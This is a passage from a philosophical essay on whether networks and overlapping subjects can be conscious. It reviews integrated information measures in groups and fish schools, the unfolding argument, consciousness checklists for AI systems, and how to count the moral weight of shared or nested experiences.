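The definition of a systemic property implies that if each brain is conscious because of such a property, brains can't also combine into a larger mind. Defenders of overlap will dislike this, since it is another ban on nesting. But natural boundaries can overlap, as those of France and the European Union do, and the loop between A and C in version 3 is as real as the larger group that contains it.

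Integrated information theory (IIT) has an exact rule for boundaries, but Fekete and colleagues doubt that the rule gives a stable answer. Φ depends on a system's present state, so the conscious region could change from one moment to the next. They imagine that someone's conscious region is at the back of the brain while the person watches a film, and that a completely separate region takes over when the person discusses it. It would then be hard to explain why the viewer and the speaker are the same subject. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues confirm in *Integrated information theory* (2026) that under IIT the exact regions would typically change all the time, though this doesn't mean they would jump as far as in the film example.

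The result also depends on how finely we divide the system, how long a time step we use and what we count as a state. Under IIT, we choose the options that give the highest values. For the corridor, we would have to analyse A both as one element and as thousands of transistors, over microseconds as well as seconds, and compare the results.

### Measuring integration in groups

According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system, and it isn't well defined for one. Researchers have instead used proxies that capture some of Φ's features. Several have applied these proxies to groups, which is the closest anyone has come to testing the network claim in the field.

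Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, studied groups of people and computers. For their smallest groups they used a measure called "empirical phi", which compares a whole group with two parts of it, M₁ and M₂:

Φ_E = *I*(group before; group now) − *I*(M₁ before; M₁ now) − *I*(M₂ before; M₂ now)

Here *I* is mutual information, and M₁ and M₂ are the two parts that depend on each other least. The measure is high when the whole group's past predicts its present much better than each part's past predicts that part's present.

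| | Work groups | Wikipedia editors | Internet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | Four people | Everyone who edited an article before its rating changed | 100 computers, sampled from as many as 1.6 million |
| Counts as "on" | Speaking, or sending a message | Making an edit | Sending data |
| Time between "before" and "now" | 2 seconds face to face, or one message online | One edit | A tenth of a second |
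| Result | Higher in groups that did better on varied tasks | Generally higher for better articles | Rose over six years |

The correlation among the work groups was 0.37, so the measure accounted for about 14 per cent of the differences in performance. Without one borderline outlier, the correlation dropped to 0.29. Some of the 68 groups met face to face and others used text chat. Engel and Malone (2017), in a preprint of the same name, reported similar correlations for the two kinds of group, 0.40 and 0.35 respectively.

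The number of ways to split a group in two grows exponentially with its size, so for the larger groups Engel and Malone approximated further by treating each editor or computer as a separate part instead of searching for the weakest split. On articles with 14 editors or fewer, where they could do the full search, the two methods gave correlated but different values (*r* = 0.83).

The formula for large groups also gave no answer or an impossible one in about 20 per cent of the Wikipedia cases and 67 per cent of the internet cases. Engel and Malone then removed the least variable 5 per cent of the elements and tried again, repeating this until they got a valid number. The rise in internet traffic was clear with three methods of choosing computers but disappeared when they chose them completely at random. They had expected this, because computers chosen that way rarely communicate with one another.

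These measures also rely on observation alone, which is a problem when systems share sensors. Suppose that at each step A copies a new random bit from s3, and B copies the same bit one step later. B's present output always matches A's previous one, so the pair's past shares 1 bit with its present. Neither node's own past helps to predict its own present, because each bit is random. Empirical phi is therefore 1 bit, even though no signal passes between A and B. IIT's own measure, which depends on interventions, is zero.

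The people in the work groups influenced one another by talking, but they were also working on the same tasks at the same time, and the measure doesn't separate these two sources of coordination. In their preprint, Engel and Malone speculated about group consciousness but warned that their results "don't prove that groups can be conscious". The published article presents the measure mainly as a sign of effective collaboration, which is what the evidence supports.

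### The number of fish in a school

A study of fish schools came closer to IIT's own calculation. For *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory*, Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020) filmed schools of two to five ayu in a shallow tank. They made four recordings of schools of three and three recordings of each other size, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes.

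In the main analysis, a fish counted as "on" when it had another fish within a certain distance and another within its field of view. The researchers tried many distances and fields of view, turned each recording into a series of on-off patterns, and calculated Φ with software for version 3.0 of the theory. The table gives the average over a range of distances.

| Fish in the school | Φ with all-round vision | Φ with a small blind spot |
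|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.391 | 1.470 |

A blind spot lowered Φ in schools of two or three fish but raised it in schools of four or five. Niizato and colleagues suggest that a kind of leadership appears once there are four fish. When exactly one fish in a larger school with the blind spot was "off", it was the fish in front 94 per cent of the time. With all-round vision, the figure was 13 per cent for four fish and 21 per cent for five. But the 94 per cent figure may partly follow from the definitions, because a front fish that can't see behind it is the most likely to have no other fish in view.

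The researchers also assumed the network's wiring. They treated every fish as affecting itself and every other fish, because all the fish came close to one another at some point. To save time, they tested only the cuts that separate one fish from the rest. Even so, they put the practical limit at seven or eight fish.

Their most useful result for assessing other networks came from a computer simulation. They expected Φ to be zero when the simulated fish did not respond to one another, but it was above zero and grew with the size of the school. One reason they give is that if one fish is near another, the second is also near the first, so with all-round vision no pattern can have only one fish "on". The method of recording the data had created a dependence between fish that did not respond to one another.

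Niizato and colleagues also report in their results that their simulated schools don't show the same change between three and four fish, but write in their discussion that the schools do. So anyone who reports a Φ for a group should also report Φ for a similar group whose members don't interact.

### A test that works on people

Doctors already use a different measure, the perturbational complexity index, with brain-injured patients. It measures how varied the brain's electrical response is after a magnetic pulse, and conscious people reliably score higher than unconscious people. The index grew out of the experiments that List cited in support of IIT. It has an important advantage over the group measures because the pulse is an intervention, like setting A by hand.

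Researchers could calibrate the index because people can tell us about their experiences. Someone who wakes from an anaesthetic can say whether they remember anything, and researchers can compare the answer with that person's score. This evidence is imperfect, since people can forget an experience, but we have nothing like it for the corridor network. Nobody has identified one state in which the network is conscious and another in which it isn't, so we wouldn't know what score to look for.

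A high score would also be ambiguous. A pulse sent into the bottom of a large feedforward network could cause a widespread and varied response at every level above. The index might then be high even though Φ was zero and recurrent processing theory implied no experience. This conflict doesn't arise in a human brain, which always has loops.

According to Barrett and colleagues, the results also fit weaker versions of IIT, which are used only to look for signs of consciousness in brains, and arguably global workspace theory. Because the index describes how activity spreads through a brain, it doesn't identify the borders of a conscious system. A version for machines might be worth developing, but it would need its own evidence.

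### A twin without loops

Some critics use the unfolding argument against IIT. It relies on the fact that a feedforward network can reproduce what a recurrent one does. In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) also direct it at recurrent processing theory.

Suppose that in version 2 each node adds the last number it received from the other to its own count of active sensors. Someone stands in the middle of the corridor, so each node counts 2. After one exchange each node sends 4, and after two exchanges each sends 6. We can get the same result without a loop, so that no signal returns to where it started, by building three copies of each node and arranging them in three rows. The copies in the first row count the sensors. Each copy in the second row counts them again and adds the number it receives from the other node's copy in the first row. The third row does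 the same with the numbers from the second, and both of its copies send 6 to C.

Longer exchanges need more rows, so the twin can become enormous, but it gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs over the period we built it for. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes how, under IIT, a system with a Φ above zero can therefore have a feedforward twin with a Φ of zero.

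If the original were a person who said "I see red", the twin would say it too. IIT implies that the person is right and the twin has no experience. If we trust the twin's report, the theory is false, and if we don't, no report could count for or against it. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are "either false or outside the realm of science".

One reply to the unfolding argument is that researchers can measure brain activity as well as behaviour, and a brain with loops would look quite different in a scanner from its unfolded twin. If behaviour were the only permitted evidence, the argument would also count against almost every other theory of consciousness. For example, an unfolded twin could reproduce a person's behaviour without the broadcast that workspace theory requires.

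Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that IIT undermines itself. Its axioms rest on what people report about their own experience. But if the theory is true, reports can occur without any experience, so we can't rely on them to support the axioms.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks introspection alone establishes IIT, but it is less convincing as an objection to experiments on humans. We can accept that ordinary people's reports are mostly accurate, use them to find out which brain activity goes with experience, and stay uncertain about an unusual machine that gives the same reports. The drawback is that our evidence comes almost entirely from brains, all of which have loops.

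An engineer can still tell version 2 and its twin apart under the unfolding argument. Changing the output of one device in the twin's second row changes nothing in its first row, whereas a change to A in version 2 affects B, which then affects A. The argument makes it hard to know whether this difference matters for experience, and that has to affect how much we trust each theory.

### Checklists and the unit to assess

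As a practical response to this uncertainty, researchers use indicator lists. They list properties that theories associate with consciousness and check which ones an artificial system has. Patrick Butlin and colleagues published influential work of this kind in 2023 and 2025. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues welcome this work in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), but point out that it depends on philosophical assumptions such as computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness.

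We also can't apply a list of indicators until we have chosen a system to apply it to. For example, two simple indicators are that a system has feedback and that it receives information from sensors it contains. In version 3, A alone has neither if we treat it as a single device. A and C together have feedback but no sensors, and the whole network has both.

Someone who uses a checklist of indicators needs a rule for where the system's boundaries lie, and should report the result for more than one unit. Without such a rule, an assessor could choose the largest unit, which is likely to have the most indicators. Suppose a guard watches the network's output on a screen. The network and the guard together would have every indicator on any list, because the guard has them all, but we wouldn't conclude that the sensors had helped to create a second mind.

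The same choice arises with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Chandaria and colleagues report that David Chalmers has distinguished several things that a user might be talking to:

- the model itself
- one piece of hardware that runs it
- a "thread", which has the memory and context of a single conversation
- a "virtual instance", which can persist across conversations.

Chalmers's preferred candidates are virtual instances when one model produces the conversation, and threads when several models take turns behind what seems to be a single speaker. These candidates can overlap, since two conversations may use the same model and even the same hardware, although each has its own context. If both threads were conscious, the machinery they have in common would be a shared part of the kind Roelofs requires, but it could still produce two separate experiences.

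Chandaria and colleagues also offer a way to combine theories that disagree. They describe a system at five levels:

1. what it does
2. how it computes
3. how its parts affect one another
4. how it maintains itself as an organism
5. how it interacts with its environment.

A workspace theorist would look mainly at how the system computes, a supporter of IIT at how its parts affect one another, and a supporter of Seth's biological view at how it maintains itself. An assessor estimates how likely each of these three levels is to be the one that matters, and how strongly the evidence at that level suggests consciousness. The overall figure is the average of the evidence estimates, weighted by how likely each level is to matter.

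Depending on these choices, the results for current language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. This range shows how much the answer depends on what the assessor already believes. Chandaria and colleagues warn that it isn't an empirical estimate of the probability that such models are conscious. They also checked that their model gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat. The human is a good check, but using the thermostat assumes part of the answer, because a supporter of IIT could accept that a simple device with the right loops has a little experience. The corridor network is more like the thermostat than the human.

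### Verdicts on the three versions

We can apply the procedure to the corridor using the map from the engineer's tests. The candidates are the single nodes, the pairs and trio that form loops, and the whole network with its sensors. The table shows what workspace theory, recurrent processing theory and IIT imply about each candidate, assuming that the nodes are simple counters with no loops inside.

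| Claim | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each node has an experience | No support | No support | No support |
| The network has one experience | No support | Some support for A and B as a pair, but not for the whole | Some support for the three nodes together |
| A and B share an experience | No support | No support, since the pair would be one subject | No support for A and B themselves, but two loops might share C |

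"Some support" means that at least one of these theories allows it, not that it is likely. Under IIT, for example, whether version 3 is conscious still depends on how the nodes respond to their signals.

The last cell depends on the most assumptions. The two loops would have to be two subjects under recurrent processing theory, C would have to have an experience of its own, and overlap would have to be possible. Even then, as with the Hogan twins, we would still have to ask whether there was one experience or two copies.

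The table leaves out Seth's biological view and Roelofs's view of minimal subjects, because each gives the same answer for all three versions.

Some invented numbers show how the final weighing works. Suppose two people assess the claim that the three nodes in version 3 are conscious together. Both give it a probability of 0.01 if computation is what matters, 0.5 if causal structure is, and 0 if life is. Both also give a 0.6 chance that computation is what matters. But one gives causal structure a 0.1 chance and the other gives it 0.01, with the rest going to life.

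- With 0.1 for causal structure: 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.056
- With 0.01 for causal structure: 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.011

The first figure is about five times the second, although the two people agree on all of the network's wiring. They would disagree much less about version 1. The causal-structure probability falls to 0, so if they both lower the computational probability to 0.001, they both get 0.0006.

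## Moral status when subjects overlap

Even if we knew that nodes A and B were conscious and shared a pain, we would still have to decide how much the pain mattered. Suppose a faulty sensor causes one pain of intensity 10, and both nodes feel it. If we count by subject, A and B each suffer 10, so the total is 20. If we count by token experience, there is only one pain, so the total is 10. The two methods agree whenever each experience has exactly one subject, so we never have to choose between them in everyday moral reasoning.

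The choice of method can change what we ought to do. If an engineer could either repair the sensor or relieve a dog's pain of intensity 15, repairing the sensor would take priority under one method and helping the dog would under the other.

### One pain with two sufferers

In 2024 Roelofs and the philosopher Jeff Sebo compared the two methods. They think brain-to-brain connections or artificial minds might one day allow subjects to share an experience, though they don't argue that anyone actually does, and they ask what would follow if it happened.

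One of their cases favours counting by subject. In it, you and a friend share the sensations of your left hand and nothing else, and someone hits the hand with a hammer. This seems about as bad as hitting two separate people. If the pain has an intensity of 10 and we count it only once, two strangers with pains of 6 each would have a stronger claim to the last painkillers, although you and your friend are both in much worse pain.

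Another case favours counting by token experience. Suppose that every human body contains many nearly identical subjects, as some answers to the problem of the many imply, and that they all share the body's experiences. A large person then contains far more subjects than a small one, but hitting the large person's hand doesn't seem any worse than hitting the small person's.

Roelofs and Sebo reconcile these reactions by counting token experiences and arguing that an experience is often good or bad because of what it contributes to the rest of a mind. They use the example of the Hogan twins tasting ketchup. If the twins share the taste, it is part of a pleasant experience for one and an unpleasant experience for the other, so the taste itself seems neither good nor bad. The shared sensation in the hand could similarly produce separate suffering in you and your friend. On a weaker version of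 this view, the sensation is somewhat bad in itself, but most of the harm lies in things you don't share, such as your fear of being hit again.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference this makes. In each row, each person suffers 10 units, and the total is the shared part plus twice the unshared part.

| Case | Shared | Unshared, for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensation isn't bad in itself | 0 | 10 | 20 |
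| The sensation is slightly bad in itself | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| All the badness is in the sensation | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The two subjects share their whole experience | 10 | 0 | 10 |

People sometimes enjoy experiences that would normally be unpleasant, such as horror films and exhausting climbs, which suggests that context affects whether an experience is unpleasant. But some pains seem awful whatever else is going on. Roelofs and Sebo reply that we may be unable to stop such pains from spoiling the rest of our experience. They accept that their view would be hard to defend if neuroscientists found a separate brain mechanism that produces unpleasantness by itself.

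This solution also works less well for simple minds. You and your friend have plans, memories and fears that you don't share, but A and B might have hardly any experience apart from the shared pain. The total would then be close to 10, even though two subjects would be suffering.

Javier-Castellanos (2023), in *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?*, argues against counting pains instead of sufferers. In the paper's example, Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines, you have one spare painkiller, and Manuel will later split into two people. On the "cohabitation account", both people already share his body, so giving him the painkiller would seem to help two people instead of one. Intuitively, though, his future split gives you no extra reason to choose him. A defender of the account can reply that the two people share one pain, but Javier-Castellanos thinks this reply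 fails, partly because it gives the wrong answer about people like the Hogan twins. Javier-Castellanos objects that pains are bad only because they are bad for someone, so we shouldn't treat the pains themselves as what matters.

Roelofs and Sebo can treat the two cases differently because the twins share a little of their experience, while the two people in Manuel's body share all of it. This fits most people's intuitions about both cases, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because their method still gives no weight to a second sufferer who shares everything with the first.

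### Would larger people matter more?

The philosopher Jonathan Simon used the comparison between large and small people to argue against materialism in 2017. Cutter quotes the principle behind his argument, which Simon calls Hedonic Beneficence. It says that if one option relieves the pain of more experiencers than another, and everything else is equal, we ought to choose it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

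1. If materialism is true, each person's body contains a vast number of overlapping subjects that feel the person's pain.
2. Larger people have more parts, and so contain far more of these subjects.
3. By Hedonic Beneficence, if two patients are in equal pain, we ought to treat the larger one first.
4. That is absurd, so materialism is false.

A tiny difference in size would be enough to decide which patient comes first, as in Builes and Hare's argument about the whale. If only groups of neurons could be conscious, the patient with more neurons would come first.

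Roelofs replies that Hedonic Beneficence is true only if we count experiencers by near-identity, as Lewis proposed for everyday objects. The other main reply is to count token experiences, which fits the analysis in Sutton's *The Supervenience Solution to the Too-Many-Thinkers Problem*.

Cutter has two objections to counting token experiences. One is that if A is already in severe pain, it seems worse to make B feel that same pain too. The other is that there may be as many experiences as subjects. If a pain is a complex event in the brain, then the same event without the movement of one particle would presumably also be a pain. The second objection is more serious, because someone who counts experiences also needs a rule for near-duplicate pains. But we could count pains that overlap almost entirely as one, which seems no more arbitrary than doing the same for people.

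Cutter adds that moral conclusions could change even if every body contained exactly two subjects. Many people think we must keep a promise unless breaking it would prevent something much worse. If each body contains twice as many sufferers as we thought, preventing the suffering of fewer people might be enough to justify breaking a promise. But we presumably set that threshold by thinking about cases involving whole people, so we could double it when we double the count.

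Cutter thinks that deeply held moral beliefs can sometimes count against a metaphysical theory, though it may seem wrong to reject a theory of consciousness because we dislike its moral results. His example is the theory that only masses of atoms exist and that each ceases to exist when it loses an atom. If that were true, nobody would be bound by a promise made last month. He agrees, however, that nobody should conclude that recycling helps the environment just because we would otherwise have no duty to recycle.

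That theory would undermine almost all of morality, whereas Simon's argument would undermine only Hedonic Beneficence, a rule about numbers. We find that rule plausible because we have always applied it to cases where each body seemed to contain one subject. If we discovered that bodies contained billions of subjects, revising the rule would be more reasonable than rejecting the discovery. So the odd moral results are at most weak evidence against overlap.

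### Hidden subjects in brains

A brain might also contain subjects whose experiences the person can't notice or report. In *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, Crummett (2022) takes seriously the possibility that ordinary adults contain such subjects, who have morally significant experiences but aren't responsible for some or all of the person's choices. If so, a prison sentence might also punish a subject who had no part in the crime. Counting experiences instead of subjects wouldn't solve this problem, because only subjects can be guilty.

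Researchers at Rethink Priorities, the organisation behind Gottlieb's work on octopuses, studied what this possibility would mean for comparing humans with other animals. They considered the following argument:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they worked in isolation.
2. A part that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious inside a larger conscious system.
3. So some parts of brains are conscious.

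A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a chicken's has about 220 million. If there were one subject for every 220 million neurons, a human would contain roughly 400 subjects for each one in a chicken. Even someone who doubted the argument might have to take this seriously. If they gave each premise a probability of 0.2, and counted one subject per brain if either was false, the expected number of subjects in a human brain would be

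0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

The researchers nevertheless recommend against acting on the hypothesis yet, partly because it might not change the decisions they care about. By some estimates, which value a year of a chicken's life as highly as a year of a human's, campaigns for better treatment of chickens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. The researchers hadn't checked these estimates. But even if the figure were only 500, it would still exceed the factor of about 400 by which the hypothesis could favour humans.

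Taking hidden subjects seriously could also be a reason to spend much more on studying ants and mites. If a theory is permissive enough to imply that small parts of a brain are conscious, it probably implies that many tiny animals are too, and about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time.

The researchers also think the hypothesis is very unlikely. Some theories of consciousness identify brain activity that accompanies people's reports of experience, but we can't assume that similar activity produces experience in anything that can't report it. Nor does a human brain necessarily contain over 400,000 fly-like minds just because it has that many times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. A fly's brain evolved to run a whole fly, while a small group of human neurons evolved to do one job for the rest of the brain. This difference is a good reason to doubt that tiny groups of neurons are conscious,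 but it doesn't apply to a whole hemisphere, since people can live and speak with only one.

The researchers don't think anyone's estimate of the hypothesis's probability is stable enough to guide large decisions. Someone could equally propose that small brains suffer more intensely because they have fewer ways to dampen pain. Until there is better evidence, the researchers suggest treating different types of brain neutrally, or at least limiting how much anyone spends based on such theories.

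Their calculations assumed for simplicity that hidden subjects don't overlap. When readers questioned this in the online discussion, one of the researchers, writing in a personal capacity, proposed several ways to avoid double counting. We can try them on version 3, supposing that the loop of A and C, the loop of B and C, and the trio are all conscious:

- If two systems together make up a third, count any two of them. This gives two subjects.
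- Group systems that overlap heavily, and count one from each group. Each loop contains two of the trio's three nodes, so if we group systems that share more than half of their combined nodes, all three end up together. This gives one subject.
- Let each node mark out only one system, even if it contributes to several. A can mark out one loop, B the other and C the trio, which gives three subjects.

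The researcher thinks the choice between such rules is partly moral, and suggests giving some weight to each. Without any rule, spending on whales and elephants might take priority over spending on people just because those animals have more neurons.

### Adding up minds without clear borders

A rule for double counting helps only if we can say which systems there are to count. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, doubts that we can, because he thinks minds blur into one another and into their surroundings. This is a problem for utilitarians, who want to add up everyone's welfare, with "each to count for one". If Block's nation of China were conscious, we could count the citizens and the nation, but we would also have to decide whether to count the nation without one unimportant citizen.

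Tomasik considers several ways to choose what to count:

- Counting only the smallest minds leaves out the nation, and counting only the largest leaves out its citizens, although they would all still be conscious.
- Counting every group of atoms produces an astronomical number of subjects, including half of your brain combined with half of a stranger's.
- Counting only groups whose parts are next to each other still includes your body with a bit of the air in front of your forehead.
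- Counting the smallest system that carries out the process behind a particular feeling, such as fear, leaves out the air. But we would need a list of all the processes that matter, and we might miss some.

He would like a method that doesn't divide the world into individuals, but it is hard to assess welfare without asking whose it is. For now he keeps what he calls a "hacky" approach, in which he picks out the obvious levels of organisation, finds the fairly unified systems at each level, weights each system by how sentient it seems, and adds up the results. He would also distrust any neater theory that failed to recognise how terrible ordinary animal suffering is.

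Fuzzy borders are less of a problem if we count experiences rather than subjects. We can measure how much rain has fallen without deciding how many clouds it came from, and we might similarly estimate how much pain there is without counting subjects. If there could be 1.34 subjects, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest, counting by subject might turn a pain of 10 into 13.4. If the number of subjects were indeterminate, the total pain would be too. But experiences may also have fuzzy borders, so counting them reduces Tomasik's problem without solving it.

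### A network that might suffer

These disagreements matter more for some networks than for others. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 0.01 chance that version 3 can suffer, and that if it can, a fault would cause one pain of intensity 10. The table shows the expected harm under different ways of counting subjects, assuming every subject counted feels the whole pain.

| What the engineer counts | Harm if it can suffer | Expected harm |
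|---|---|---|
| One token pain | 10 | 0.1 |
| A and B as two subjects | 20 | 0.2 |
| All 511 groupings as subjects | 5,110 | 51.1 |

The choice between the first two rows only doubles the result, while the two people in the earlier example, who agreed about all the wiring, gave probabilities of consciousness that differed by a factor of about five. So if A and B are the only candidates, whether they are conscious matters more than how we count them. If every grouping counts as a subject, the method of counting matters far more, because adding a sensor would double the number of groupings and the expected harm, even if the sensor did nothing useful. That is a good reason not to combine counting by subject with a theory that makes every grouping a subject.

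Under Tomasik's approach, the engineer would count both the nodes and the network they form, but give each very little weight. Rethink Priorities' reasoning would support spending little on such a network while looking for better evidence. Even if the network were conscious, its experiences might feel neither good nor bad, in which case there would be no welfare to add up under either approach.

The engineer also couldn't assume that the network and its nodes felt the same way. Roelofs and Sebo expect a whole to resemble its parts when the parts are few and large, since it would be hard for a mind to be pleased if both its halves were miserable. But a mind with a million tiny parts might be content while every one of them suffered. In a network of that size, the engineer could infer little about the nodes from evidence that the whole was content.
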